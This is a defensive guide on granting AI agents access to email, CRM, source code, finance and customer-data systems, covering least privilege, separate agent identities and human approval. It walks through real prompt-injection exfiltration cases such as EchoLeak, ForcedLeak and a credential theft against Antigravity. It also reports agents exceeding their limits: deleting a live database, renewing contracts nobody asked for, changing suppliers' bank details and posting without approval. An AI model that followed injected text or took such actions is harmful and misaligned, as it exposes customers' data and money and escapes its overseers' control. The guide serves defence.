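# What to require before connecting an AI agent to email, CRM, source code, finance and customer data

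## What connecting an agent to a business system involves

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions with little or no human input between steps. The model reads and writes text, and it acts through tools, which are operations the surrounding software offers it, such as searching a mailbox, updating a customer's record or issuing a refund. Organisations connect agents to email, source code, finance software, stores of customer data and the CRM (customer relationship management) system, where sales and support staff keep track of customers. A connection is the access that lets an agent read from or act in one of these systems. Connections let an agent do useful work beyond producing text, but they also make it possible for the agent to send the wrong file, pay the wrong invoice or delete a database.

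Someone therefore has to decide whether to allow a connection and how much it should permit. This decision is the gate, and it has to be made before the connection goes live and again whenever something relevant changes.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose a support worker at an online shop asks an agent to answer the customer who wrote about a late parcel. The agent's software puts the request into a prompt, the text the model works from, along with the developer's standing instructions and a description of each available tool. The model then writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and fills in its details. In this case, the tool call specifies a search of today's inbox for the word "parcel". At this point the model has only requested the search and has not accessed the mailbox.

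Software called a connector then turns the tool call into the form the mail system expects and attaches a credential, which is a secret or cryptographic proof that a system accepts as evidence of who is calling. In connections like this one, the credential is usually a token, which carries a stated set of permissions and normally expires after a time. A scope is the label in a token for a kind of operation it permits. For example, one scope might cover reading mail and another sending it.

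The mail system makes two checks. Authentication establishes who is calling by confirming that the token is genuine and still valid. Authorisation establishes whether the caller may perform the requested action, in this case by confirming that the token covers both reading and this mailbox. If both checks pass, the mail system returns the customer's message and the agent's software adds the text to the prompt. The model works from the longer prompt, may look up the delivery through a second connection, and writes another tool call to send a reply. The connector presents the token, the mail system repeats its checks, and the reply goes out under the shop's name.

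Neither check tests whether anyone at the shop wanted to send this message to this person. A scope for sending mail typically permits sending anything to anyone. If the model writes a tool call that forwards the whole inbox to a stranger, the connector attaches the same token and both checks pass.

The standard precaution is least privilege, which means giving every user and program only the access its task requires. The support agent needs access to one shared inbox, not the finance director's. Organisations often fail to apply this. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which six national cyber agencies wrote together in 2026, gives the examples of a calendar bot with access to everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

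### Hostile text and the confused deputy

In the parcel example, the customer wrote part of the prompt. A customer could therefore include a line telling the agent to forward the last fifty messages to an outside address before it replies. This is prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in material that an agent reads and the agent follows them.

The weakness comes from how language models work. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which people typed database commands into web forms. Programmers learned to stop that attack by passing a visitor's input to the database separately from the command, so that the database never treats the input as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next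 fragment of text from all the text so far, including the developer's instructions, the user's request and the customer's email. If a recruiter uses a model to score a CV that contains hidden instructions to approve the candidate, the model may follow them. Developers can mark outside material as data, train models to give it less weight and screen it for known tricks. These measures make an attack less likely to succeed, but David C thinks it quite possible that nothing will ever eliminate the risk.

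Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy* named the position this puts an agent in. It describes a compiler (a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run) at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to the system directory where it kept usage statistics, and the company's billing file was in the same directory. When a user named the billing file as the destination, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had permission to write there, and Tymshare lost its billing information. The compiler was the deputy, a privileged program that a user with fewer permissions had caused to use its privileges for them. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's "authority stemming from two sources", which it had no way to keep apart.

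An agent that answers customer mail also serves two parties. It may take instructions from the employee or the customer, but every tool call carries the shop's token. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. The compiler would have used the user's own reference to write the user's output, and a user with no rights over the billing file would have had no reference to it. David C argues that language models are "inherently confusable" and that no fix of this kind will work for them. The remaining option is to limit the consequences, so a designer should assume that an injection could do as much harm as an attacker with direct access to the agent's tools.

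This leads to a rule that David C takes from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. After opening a customer's email, the support agent could look up that customer's order and reply, but it could not search anyone else's records. The rule is strict enough that many of the agents companies now want would break it.

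Measured success rates for these attacks vary too widely to base a decision on any single figure. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email, and a fake marketing message tells the agent to mark a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary. When the attack worked, the summary looked ordinary and the user had no reason to suspect anything. Attackers had the advantage of seeing the conversation and knowing exactly which action to aim for, so the paper treats its rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

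Other tests found higher attack success rates for email. The *LivePI* benchmark (2026) ran 50 email cases against each of five models, and attacks succeeded in 2% to 20% of cases. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), injected text got an agent running GPT-5.2, a model since superseded, to send confidential legal correspondence to the wrong recipient up to 88.2% of the time.

Newer models do much better in some settings. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reported that no attack on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded across 129 browser scenarios. But Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for the later Claude Fable 5.1 also includes results for Opus 5 as a coding agent. A stronger automated attacker with 200 tries per scenario got through at least once in all 40 scenarios, even with injection detectors on. A weaker attacker succeeded in only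 0.39% of its attempts but got through at least once in 11 of the 40. Anthropic describes these tests as deliberately permissive, since real attackers cannot practise on the target and repeated failures may expose them. Still, an attacker who rarely succeeds on any one attempt can get through by trying many times, which matters especially for email because anyone can write to a public support address as often as they like.

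### Mistakes with no attacker

Agents also do damage that nobody intended. In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses, deleted the company's live database and all the backups stored with it, causing a 30-hour outage (OECD, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, 2026). The agent had been given a task in a test environment. When it ran into a credential problem, it ran a destructive command on the live system, according to *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026). PocketOS recovered some of its data from a three-month-old copy kept elsewhere, but permanently lost some recent data.

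Halamish and Tokarev, who work for the security vendor Cyera, drew on 7,246 public incident records and counted 188 cases between September 2023 and May 2026 in which AI systems harmed an organisation with no outside attacker involved. Such errors may not look like malfunctions. For example, the six agencies say an agent told to maximise a system's uptime might disable security updates because they require restarts.

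Defences against hostile text do not block this second route to harm, so even a perfect injection filter would not have helped PocketOS. Narrower access would have helped, and it would also have reduced what an attacker could gain from the support agent. This is the main reason to concentrate on what a connection permits, however good the model is.

### Why the decision comes before the connection

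The six agencies use a hypothetical procurement agent to illustrate how a connection can go wrong. An organisation lets the agent approve purchases and correspond with vendors. It grants the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract repositories to reduce friction, and reviews those permissions only once, at launch. Over time, other agents come to rely on its output and trust its actions. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains all of the agent's permissions, including the ability to change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs attribute the attacker's actions to the trusted agent, which delays discovery.

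Most of the damage in this story depends on choices the organisation made before any attacker appeared. The access spread beyond the agent, because whoever controlled the minor tool now controlled payments too. Other systems had also come to depend on the agent, so withdrawing its access would have interrupted work unrelated to procurement. A manager who could have refused the connection in January without disrupting anything may find in June that removing it stops three other processes.

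Data is the hardest case because revoking a token prevents the next read but doesn't recover copies that have already left. Staff who plan to watch the agent and step in may not get the chance. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and a successful injection can leave a normal-looking report.

Access is hard to decide in advance because nobody knows exactly what an agent needs until it has done some work. The agencies therefore recommend deploying in phases, widening access as evidence accumulates and narrowing it after failures. An organisation can start with copied data or narrow read access, move on to drafts that a person sends, and allow consequential actions later or never. It then revisits the access decision repeatedly, which never happened with the procurement agent.

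### What the agencies advise, and what vendors sell

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) released the guidance on 1 May with the US National Security Agency and the national cyber agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance sorts agents' risks into five categories and gives a hypothetical scenario for each.

| Risk category | What goes wrong | The agencies' scenario |
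|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent holds more access than its task needs | An attacker takes over the procurement agent's access through a minor tool |
| Design and configuration | Weak set-up, such as checking permissions only at start-up | A support agent keeps acting on old permissions after an attacker compromises a scheduling component |
| Behaviour | The agent acts in unexpected or exploitable ways | An agent that installs security patches also deletes firewall logs, because an insider asked it to |
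| Structural | Faults spread between connected agents and tools | Agents accept one another's false outputs, and one of them then picks a malicious tool |
| Accountability | Nobody can establish what caused an action | Several agents jointly handle a payment, and no one can trace the error |

The categories overlap. The patching agent is a confused deputy, like the procurement agent, and it could delete the logs only because someone had given it broad write access. An organisation can use the categories as a checklist of places to look, but not to rank one connection against another.

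The agencies advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use them only "for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Even the agent that answers parcel queries may not meet that standard, because a customer inbox contains a lot of personal information.

Vendors are selling something much broader. OpenAI's Dots are always-on agents that can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to the company's Japanese launch page, *dots のご紹介* (2026). CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling meetings, arranging travel and debugging computer systems among their workplace uses. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (2 December 2026) adds that a dot can start a refund request once its user approves, and that Dots are on by default in ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for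 large organisations. Employees at a company on that plan may therefore have an agent before anyone has considered which systems it should reach.

The guidance does not fully resolve this tension. It advises organisations to keep to low-risk tasks, but it also recommends human approval for high-impact actions and short-lived credentials for privileged ones, which would be unnecessary if every organisation did so. The most workable reading is that low-risk use is the default for now, while security practices and standards are immature, and that an organisation using agents for riskier tasks should be able to show which controls justify it.

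Five conditions come up most often as that justification, and the joint guidance supports all of them. They are meant to restrict what an agent can do when someone has fooled it or it has made a mistake, and they do little to make the model harder to fool.

- Distinct identity: the agent has its own identity and credentials, which it shares with no person and no other agent.
- Bounded delegation: the person or organisation behind the agent lends it only a stated part of their authority, for a stated purpose and time.
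- Enforcement outside the model: separate software, which no wording in a prompt can change, checks every request and blocks whatever the organisation has not allowed.
- Approval of selected actions: a person approves high-impact or hard-to-reverse actions before they happen, and the system's designers or operators choose which actions those are.
- Fast containment: staff can stop the agent, cut off its access and limit or reverse what it has done before the damage grows.

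## How risky each connection is

How strictly an organisation needs to apply the five conditions depends on how much harm the connection could do. Misreading a canteen menu does little harm, but a similar mistake in a payroll system could send out a month of wrong salaries. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for heads of security, describes three ways to assess the harm. An agent's reachable surface is the data, systems and destinations it can reach. Its effective blast radius is the harm that remains possible with the controls working. Its maximum completed effect is the worst thing it can finish before a person or a separate system has to make another decision.

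The guide illustrates the difference with an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies, which a person approves before they go out. Approval limits what the agent can send, but sensitive records the agent has already read might still leak some other way. A useful grade therefore has to cover reading, sending and acting separately.

### Six questions to ask about a connection

- How sensitive is what the agent can read? This covers everything the credential opens, including records the task never needs.
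- Can outsiders put text in front of it? Email is the obvious route, but web forms, invoices, public comments and downloaded documents work too. This is how prompt injection gets in.
- Can it send anything out? Besides messages, data can leave in shared files, in links and in requests for web pages or images.
- Can anyone undo what it does? That depends on whether a good copy exists somewhere the agent cannot reach, and on how long a repair would take.
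- Can it commit money or legal obligations? Refunds, discounts, orders and accepted contracts count as well as payments.
- Can it reach further credentials? If it can read a password, a key or a password-reset link, its reach includes whatever that opens.

The answers should describe what the token permits, whatever the agent's instructions say. A support agent told to look only at parcel queries can still read the finance director's mail if its token gives access to every mailbox. One product can also deserve several grades, because a token for searching support tickets permits much less than one for administering the ticket system.

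A connection's risk grade should be at least as severe as the worst action the agent could complete through it warrants, because averaging the answers would hide the worst one. The PocketOS deletion required no hostile text, outgoing data or payment, and it did harm because nobody could quickly undo it.

The table assumes that the agent has the same access as an employee who uses the system every day, with no extra controls. Narrower permissions would improve many of the answers.

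| System | Sensitive reading | Outsiders' text | Ways out | Undoing actions | Money and obligations | Further credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | High: contracts, personnel matters, customers' messages | Yes, from anyone who has the address | Yes, to anyone | Not once a message has gone | Yes: a reply can accept an offer | Yes: reset links and login codes |
| CRM | High: contacts, sales plans, past conversations | Yes: web forms and logged emails | Usually: messages, links, images | Partly, if the system keeps old values | Sometimes: discounts, orders, refunds | Often: secrets in notes |
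| Source code | High: trade secrets, unfixed weaknesses | Often: public bug reports, packages, web pages | Yes: published changes, network requests | The code, yes; what it did while live, often not | Indirectly: cloud bills, wrong prices | Yes: keys in files and build systems |
| Finance | High: payroll, bank details | Yes: invoices and suppliers' letters | Yes: payments and payment notices | Often not: payments may be final | Yes, directly | Sometimes: keys to bank and payment services |
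| Customer data | Very high: personal data in bulk | Yes, wherever customers fill in a field | Often: exports and shared files | Edits, with a backup; leaks, never | Indirectly: legal duties, fines, claims | Sometimes: login records and tokens |

### Email

A work mailbox is high-risk on every criterion. It holds contracts and personnel matters, anyone with the address can send text to it, and the agent can email anyone. Nobody can reliably recall a message once it has reached another company's server. Even a friendly reply accepting a supplier's terms may bind the company, depending on the applicable law.

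Access to email can give access to other accounts, because most online services let users reset a forgotten password through an emailed link. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes a hypothetical message that tells an assistant to forward its owner's password-reset emails to the attacker and then delete them. Whoever controls an agent with access to a mailbox may therefore get into every account that resets through it, unless the account has a second check. For grading purposes, a mailbox is about as sensitive as the most sensitive of those accounts.

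The best-documented email case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions from their mail, files and chats. Aim Labs, a security research group, found that an outsider could send an employee one email that made Copilot leak company data when the employee later asked it about something else. The employee did not have to click on anything. Any data the model had been given at that point could have leaked, including the chat history and whatever Copilot had fetched from the employee's mailbox, stored files, internal sites and Teams chats (Ravia, 2025, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*).

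*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes an attack that got data out of Copilot through a web address. A manager grading the connection might have missed this risk, because Copilot could not send emails on its own. Copilot's answer included an image with the data in its address, and the employee's browser sent the data to the attacker when it automatically tried to load the image. The attack got past Microsoft's filter for hostile instructions, its filter for outside links and its list of approved image sources.

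Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before the details became public on 11 June. Neither knew of any customer who had lost data. According to Ravia, Aim Labs knew of no administrator setting that could have prevented the attack. A customer could still have reduced the loss by limiting the data Copilot could access, which is a good reason to grade sensitivity even when the vendor appears to have addressed the other risks.

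Similar flaws have followed. OECD's *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026) describes one from June 2026 that exposed emails and authentication codes, the short numbers many services send to confirm a login. The attack needed a single click on a genuine Microsoft link, according to The Next Web. Microsoft patched it. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026) describes another Copilot flaw, patched by Microsoft in August, that attackers could have used to extract data through a crafted link. Each patch closed one route, but an assistant like this still has to read outside text and company data together to be useful.

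### CRM

Much of the text in a CRM comes from outsiders, as it does in email, even though the records can look like the company's own. Web forms create records directly, and support systems often log customers' emails word for word. An agent may also be able to message customers, offer discounts or cancel orders. Staff can restore a single changed field if the system keeps old values, but a bad mass edit takes much longer to fix.

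CRM notes are especially risky because customers and support staff paste passwords and access keys into them while trying to fix a problem. In the Salesloft Drift thefts of August 2025, the thieves searched Salesforce records for these credentials.

ForcedLeak, a flaw in Salesforce's Agentforce platform for building agents, could be exploited through a web form that businesses use to collect enquiries from possible customers. Noma Labs, another security research group, submitted an enquiry with instructions hidden in it. When an employee asked the agent to deal with the enquiry, it followed Noma's instructions as well as the employee's, looked up the email addresses of other possible customers and sent them to a web domain that Noma controlled. Salesforce's list of approved destinations should have stopped this, but one domain on the list had expired and Noma had bought it for $5.

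*ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025) reproduces Noma's disclosure, which lists contact details, sales plans, internal messages and years of past conversations as the data at risk. Any organisation that used Agentforce with this kind of form was exposed. Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025 and published it on 25 September. By then, according to The Hacker News (2025), Salesforce had secured the domain again and started to block its agents from sending output to web addresses outside a trusted list. These fixes closed the route for sending data out, but agents still read what strangers write in the form, so a customer should expect some hostile text to get through.

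Salesforce also announced in its *Security Advisories* for August 2025 that a person will have to confirm standard agent actions such as cancelling an order, changing a customer's contact details or resetting a password. The company gave prompt injection as the reason. A CRM agent that can reset passwords can affect credentials even if nobody has pasted any into a note.

By April 2026 another firm, Capsule Security, had found a new way to extract data from Agentforce through a public form, and a similar flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Studio (OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) covers both). Attackers could use the Agentforce flaw to have customer enquiries emailed to them (Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026)). A list of trusted web addresses does not cover email. Salesforce and Microsoft have patched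 these flaws too.

### Source code

Source code differs from the other systems because what the agent writes can run. Many companies automatically test and release changes once someone accepts them, so an agent that can accept its own changes can alter the live product. Developers can usually restore the old code from its recorded history in minutes, but they need a separate backup to recover customer records that the new code deleted, and they cannot take back a secret it published.

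Outsiders can attack a coding agent through the material it reads, which may include bug reports that anyone can file, documentation on the web, and packages (ready-made code written by other people). Willison describes a connector for GitHub, a code-hosting service, through which an agent could read public bug reports and private code, and publish proposed changes. An attacker could file a bug report telling the agent to copy private code into a public proposal.

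Developers also leave keys in configuration files, so a coding agent can often read further credentials. Willison's *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* quotes a 2025 demonstration by the security firm PromptArmor against Google's coding tool Antigravity. Hidden text on a web page disguised as an integration guide got the tool to collect credentials and code from the developer's files and send them out through a browser. Direct spending is a smaller worry here, although an agent that can start cloud servers can run up a large bill.

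OpenAI's guide describes a narrower arrangement, in which a developer asks an agent to fix a bug and the agent may inspect the code, run approved tests and propose a change. The code contains instructions to install an unapproved package and switch off a security test. Separate rules on the code repository block both steps, and the agent has no permission to merge its proposal into the main code. It may still waste time or propose something harmful, but nothing it does reaches the live product.

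### Finance

A payment may be impossible to reverse. A bank can sometimes recall a transfer, but it often needs the recipient's cooperation, and a thief will have moved the money by then. Finance systems also take in text from outsiders, such as suppliers' invoices. Fraudsters were sending false notices of changed bank details long before companies connected agents to payment systems.

An agent can also commit a company to a contract without exceeding its spending limit. In another example from OpenAI, an invoice agent notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that it can keep working. The supplier and the amount may both be within its permissions, but the renewal is still a new contract that nobody asked for, and it can happen without an attacker. An agent can also lose a company income. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security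 Risk* (2025) reports a test in which researchers got an agent to reveal credit card details and book a trip for $0.

The control particular to finance is separation of duties, which means dividing a transaction so that nobody can complete it alone. Someone who could add a supplier, approve its invoice and release the payment could pay a company they had invented. An agent with all three permissions creates the same risk, even if a different employee starts each step. So does an agent that prepares a payment with one employee's permissions and approves it with another's. Requiring a person to approve the payment helps only if the agent cannot give that approval itself, for example by following an approval link in a mailbox it can open.

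The principle has legal force in some places. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires companies listed in the United States to assess their controls over financial reporting every year. In the EU, technical standards under the Digital Operational Resilience Act require banks, insurers and other financial firms to grant only the access necessary and to avoid combinations of access rights that someone could use to bypass a control. Such a combination is equally risky whether a person or an agent holds the rights.

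Supervisors' expectations for agents specifically are less developed, at least in the UK. In March 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority and three other regulators published a joint paper on agents, which TechRound (2026) describes as a foresight paper on data protection, cybersecurity and competition. Such papers identify issues but do not set requirements. A UK finance team should therefore assume that its supervisor will judge an agent by the existing rules on controls and accountability.

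### Stores of customer data

A store of customer data, such as the database behind a shop's website, holds in one place information that is otherwise scattered across mailboxes and CRM notes. Reading is the main danger, because one query may return every customer the company has ever had, and a backup can undo a bad edit but not a leak. Customers enter their own names, addresses and reviews, so hostile text can get into the store too. It may also hold login records that lead to other accounts.

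Personal data (information about an identifiable person) brings legal duties, whether it is in a mailbox or a CRM record. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its UK counterpart, an organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment before any processing likely to put people at high risk. The assessment sets out what the organisation will do with the data, why it needs to, how this could affect the people concerned and how it will reduce the risk to them. NAVEX reports that the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), applies the same high-risk test to AI agents.

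Adding an agent can change the nature of existing data processing and so may call for a new assessment, according to the law firm Freshfields' reading of *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*, a guide that Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, published in February 2026. A shop that assessed its customer database in 2022 should review that assessment before connecting an agent to the database. The guide also singles out irreversible actions, such as deleting data or sending messages, for particular attention.

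Data minimisation is the duty to use only the personal data that a stated purpose requires. Agents tend to make this harder, because more context often improves their work. The Spanish guide warns that they may collect more data, context and memory than they strictly need, according to apd.cat's *1 call from an AI agent = 1 new data output*. Mondaq's summary of the ICO's thinking translates the duty into a design rule of least privilege, enforced by the technical set-up. The parcel agent would have access to the order and delivery address of the customer who wrote in, but not to dates of birth or anyone else's purchases. The purpose must also be specific. Lewis Silkin (2026) warns against defining it broadly just because an agent can do many things.

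These regulators' documents carry less weight than the law behind them. Covington, another law firm, points out that the ICO states in its January 2026 report that the report is not formal guidance. The legal duties still apply, and in February, according to Covington, the Dutch regulator warned that organisations using agents with broad access remain fully accountable under the GDPR.

### Grading connections together

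Two connections that look tolerable alone can be dangerous together. Suppose the shop's agent can read the CRM but can't send anything. Hostile text in one customer's record might distort a summary, but the agent can't send the other records to anyone. If someone then adds a tool for emailing delivery notices, the same text could get the agent to email those records to a stranger. A review of the email tool alone would have found little wrong, because the tool gives no access to customer records. This is why OpenAI recommends testing combinations of tools as well as each tool separately.

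A quick test for this problem is whether an agent has Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can easily get an agent with all three to hand over the data. Willison distrusts filters that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because he considers 95% a failing grade in web security, and he advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid the trifecta. Vendors have usually fixed their own products by blocking the route by which data could leave, as Salesforce did, but they cannot do that when a customer combines tools from several suppliers.

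Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this idea. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in one session, meaning one continuous run with the same prompt:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it changes the state of a system or communicates externally.

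An agent that needs all three should run only if a person, or some other reliable check, approves what it does. Meta's last property is wider than Willison's because it includes changes inside the company. For example, the Rule of Two, unlike the trifecta, covers an agent that cannot send data out but could still follow a stranger's instruction to change the delivery address on someone else's order.

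The parcel agent has all three properties under either test. It reads mail from the public, looks up customers in the CRM and sends replies. A public support desk cannot accept mail only from trusted senders, and the agent cannot find the parcel without the CRM. The remaining option is to limit what the agent can send and change. Meta suggests that a person check each message or that the agent write only to trusted recipients. Restricting replies to whoever wrote in would not be enough, since that person may be the attacker. The agent would also have to be blocked from every other customer's records, as David C's rule on privileges requires. With both limits, an attacker could extract little beyond their own order history.

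Regulators have started to use the rule. Freshfields reports that the Spanish guide includes a "rule of 2" against combining all three risk factors without further safeguards. The rule is a useful minimum, but an organisation that relied on it alone would miss several kinds of harm.

The rule's largest gap is mistakes that no attacker causes. One of Meta's examples of a compliant design is a coding agent that can change live systems with little human involvement, as long as developers filter out untrusted data. That agent could still make a mistake like the one at PocketOS. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not cover mistakes or excessive privileges, and calls it a supplement to least privilege. However, the accompanying diagram labelled every overlap between two properties "Safe", according to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025).

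In March 2026, one of Meta's own internal agents posted bad advice on a company forum without approval, which led to company and user data being exposed to unauthorised employees for about two hours, according to HackerNoobTips (2026). Neither test would have caught this incident, which was a serious breach even though no outsider wrote the text and no data had to leave the company.

Both tests also treat each property as present or absent. An agent that can refund £5 and one that can transfer £5 million both "change state", and access to one record counts the same as access to all of them. The questions about undoing actions, committing money and reaching credentials help to distinguish such cases. Credentials matter especially because they can give an agent that has two of the properties the third. For example, an agent that can read CRM notes but cannot send anything may find a key in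 those notes to a system that can.

Several agents can also complete the combination together. Suppose one agent copies a customer's hostile message into a CRM note, and a second agent later reads the note and sends email. The hostile text has then reached the second agent, even though each agent might satisfy the Rule of Two in its own session. The grade therefore has to cover every agent that reads what another has written.

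### How NVIDIA's baseline compares

NVIDIA's *Enterprise Tool Access Model* is a published starting point for several types of system. In email and instant messaging, an agent may search, read, summarise and draft, but a person reviews each message before it is sent. For source code, the agent may also create a branch (a separate working copy) and draft a change there, which must be reviewed before it enters the main code. In what NVIDIA calls systems of record, including ticketing systems, wikis and databases, the agent may draft an update but needs review before changing anything. On the wider internet, the agent may access only destinations on an explicit list. ForcedLeak shows why someone has to keep such a list up to date.

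The pattern fits the grades above fairly well, because it lets agents read and prepare work while a person decides on the steps that are hard to reverse. It is less helpful for judging how sensitive the data is. CRM, customer data and finance have no separate rows. CRM and customer data would presumably count as systems of record, which would treat a hospital's patient database the same as a staff wiki. For finance, the nearest equivalent would let an agent draft a payment for review, which maintains separation of duties as long as the reviewer is not the person who requested the payment.

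NVIDIA says reading and drafting can typically go ahead without review when the inputs are trusted and a person will use the output, but untrusted data must always trigger human review. Nearly everything in a public support inbox is untrusted, and so is any CRM record that began as a web form. With this condition, the baseline in effect requires a person to check the parcel agent's work on every customer's message. A mailbox that accepts only internal mail could justify more freedom.

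## Giving each agent its own identity

Business systems apply limits to accounts and log each request under the account's name, regardless of whether a person or a language model wrote it. The first of the five conditions, distinct identity, therefore requires that the agent have an account it shares with nobody.

### What goes wrong with a borrowed account

Suppose the shop gives the parcel agent a support worker's login. A week later, a customer complains about receiving someone else's address. The mail log shows the worker's name beside both the agent's messages and the worker's own, so nobody can tell from the log who wrote which. The manager wants to stop the agent from exporting contacts, but removing that right from the account would also take it from the worker. To cut the agent off, the shop has to change the worker's password and end every open session, which interrupts the worker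 and any other program that uses the same login.

A service account, which belongs to software instead of a person, causes the same problems when programs share it. If the parcel agent, a stock-ordering script and the nightly backup all use one account, that account must have every permission that any of them needs, so the parcel agent can read the backups. Disabling the account also stops the backups, so a manager may hesitate to do it while the agent is misbehaving.

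*Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by staff at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes it as common for people to give agents their personal and work credentials. Sharing credentials undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who did something so that they can't plausibly deny it. NIST considers this especially serious for financial transactions and health records. The problem can return after a company has fixed it, because some agents can ask users for more information during a task. If a user replies with a password, the agent can act as that user again.

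In *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, Bradshaw (2026) imagines a team that puts a procurement assistant on an existing service account to meet a deadline. Two weeks later, auditors find orders outside company policy, contracts awarded without competition and renewals at outdated prices. The agent has also changed suppliers' bank details during a data "fix", and the finance system approved the changes automatically. The investigators have only chat traces, prompt fragments and tool logs to work from. A separate account would have made the investigation easier, but with the same broad rights the agent could have placed the same orders. Bradshaw therefore asks for a named sponsor and a bounded mandate as well as a better credential.

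There is little firm evidence on how many organisations give each agent its own identity. Aembit, which sells access software for agents, offers a Cloud Security Alliance report based on a survey of 228 IT and security professionals. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about six points either way, and industry surveys rarely sample at random. A company will learn more by listing the credentials its own agents use and checking who else uses each one.

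### What the identity record should hold

A reviewer cannot judge whether an agent is doing its job from an account name alone. The company also needs to record what it approved in a registry, a central list of its agents. The parcel agent's record might look like this.

| Entry | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Support parcel agent | Appears in every log and belongs to no other agent |
| Owner | Head of customer support | Answers for the agent and decides on changes |
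| Purpose | Answer customers' questions about late parcels | Lets a reviewer spot other uses |
| Model and version | The exact model release and version of its instructions | Shows when a change calls for a new review |
| Tools | Search the inbox, look up an order, draft a reply | Makes any other tool call a warning sign |
| Approved systems | The shared support inbox and the order records | Tells administrators where the agent may have an account |
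| Risk grade | High: it reads public mail and customers' records | Sets how often to review the agent |
| Expiry | 31 March | Ends access unless the owner renews it |

Four of these entries (purpose, owner, permitted tools and risk grade) also appear in Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture*, a consultancy's guide that requires a registry entry before an agent goes live. The record should also include the model version, because a new model may behave differently with the same tools and instructions. It should show where the agent's credential comes from but never contain the secret itself.

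The owner should be a person rather than a department, because someone has to notice alerts and refuse requests. In Enterprise Security Tech's coverage of the six agencies' guidance, a commentator named Surace says someone needs to sign off on what the agent can do, which systems it can touch and which risks it may take. The head of support can do that for the parcel agent, but the developer who built it may not know whether a reply can include customers' addresses.

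### From registration to removal

Before an agent gets any accounts, its owner proposes a registry entry and someone responsible for the affected systems approves it. An administrator then creates the accounts. In Infosys's design, a human makes the approval decision, which makes sense because an agent that could register other agents could give itself a second identity with different rights.

Each time the agent runs, it has to prove that it is the agent in the record. Many agents start for one task and end minutes later, and NIST advises that their credentials should be equally short-lived. The shop can keep one lasting record for the parcel agent and give each run its own number in the logs, so an investigator can separate a faulty run from the thousands that went well.

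The owner reviews the record before it expires and whenever the model, tools or connected systems change. The most useful step is to compare the record with the logs. The owner can remove any tool the agent has not used for three months. If the agent has called a tool that the record does not list, someone has changed the set-up without approval.

When the head of support resigns, the parcel agent keeps running, and its alerts go to a mailbox that nobody reads. The shop can prevent this by linking the registry to its leaving procedure, so that an agent either passes to a named successor or stops on the owner's last day. The successor should read the agent's record and explicitly accept ownership of the agent. If an agent runs on the departing manager's own login, closing that login may stop the agent halfway through a task.

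Removing an agent means deleting its account in every connected system and closing its registry entry. The SCIM (System for Cross-domain Identity Management) standard lets one system create, update and remove accounts in others, which reduces the chance of missing one. The shop should keep the closed record and the logs for later investigations and never reuse the agent's name.

### Proving identity at run time with SPIFFE

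Any program can identify itself as the parcel agent, so its identity needs proof. Developers often use an API key, a long string that works as a password for software. NIST points out that an API key does not prove identity, because any person or program with a copy can use it.

SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a standard that replaces the stored key with a check on the running program, which it calls a workload. For the parcel agent, the workload would be the software on the shop's server that builds prompts and makes tool calls. The process has four steps.

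1. An administrator registers a name for the agent and describes the software entitled to use it, for example one particular build running on one group of servers.
2. When the agent starts, it asks an identity service for proof of its name. The service examines which code is running, on what platform, and what launched it. This examination is called attestation.
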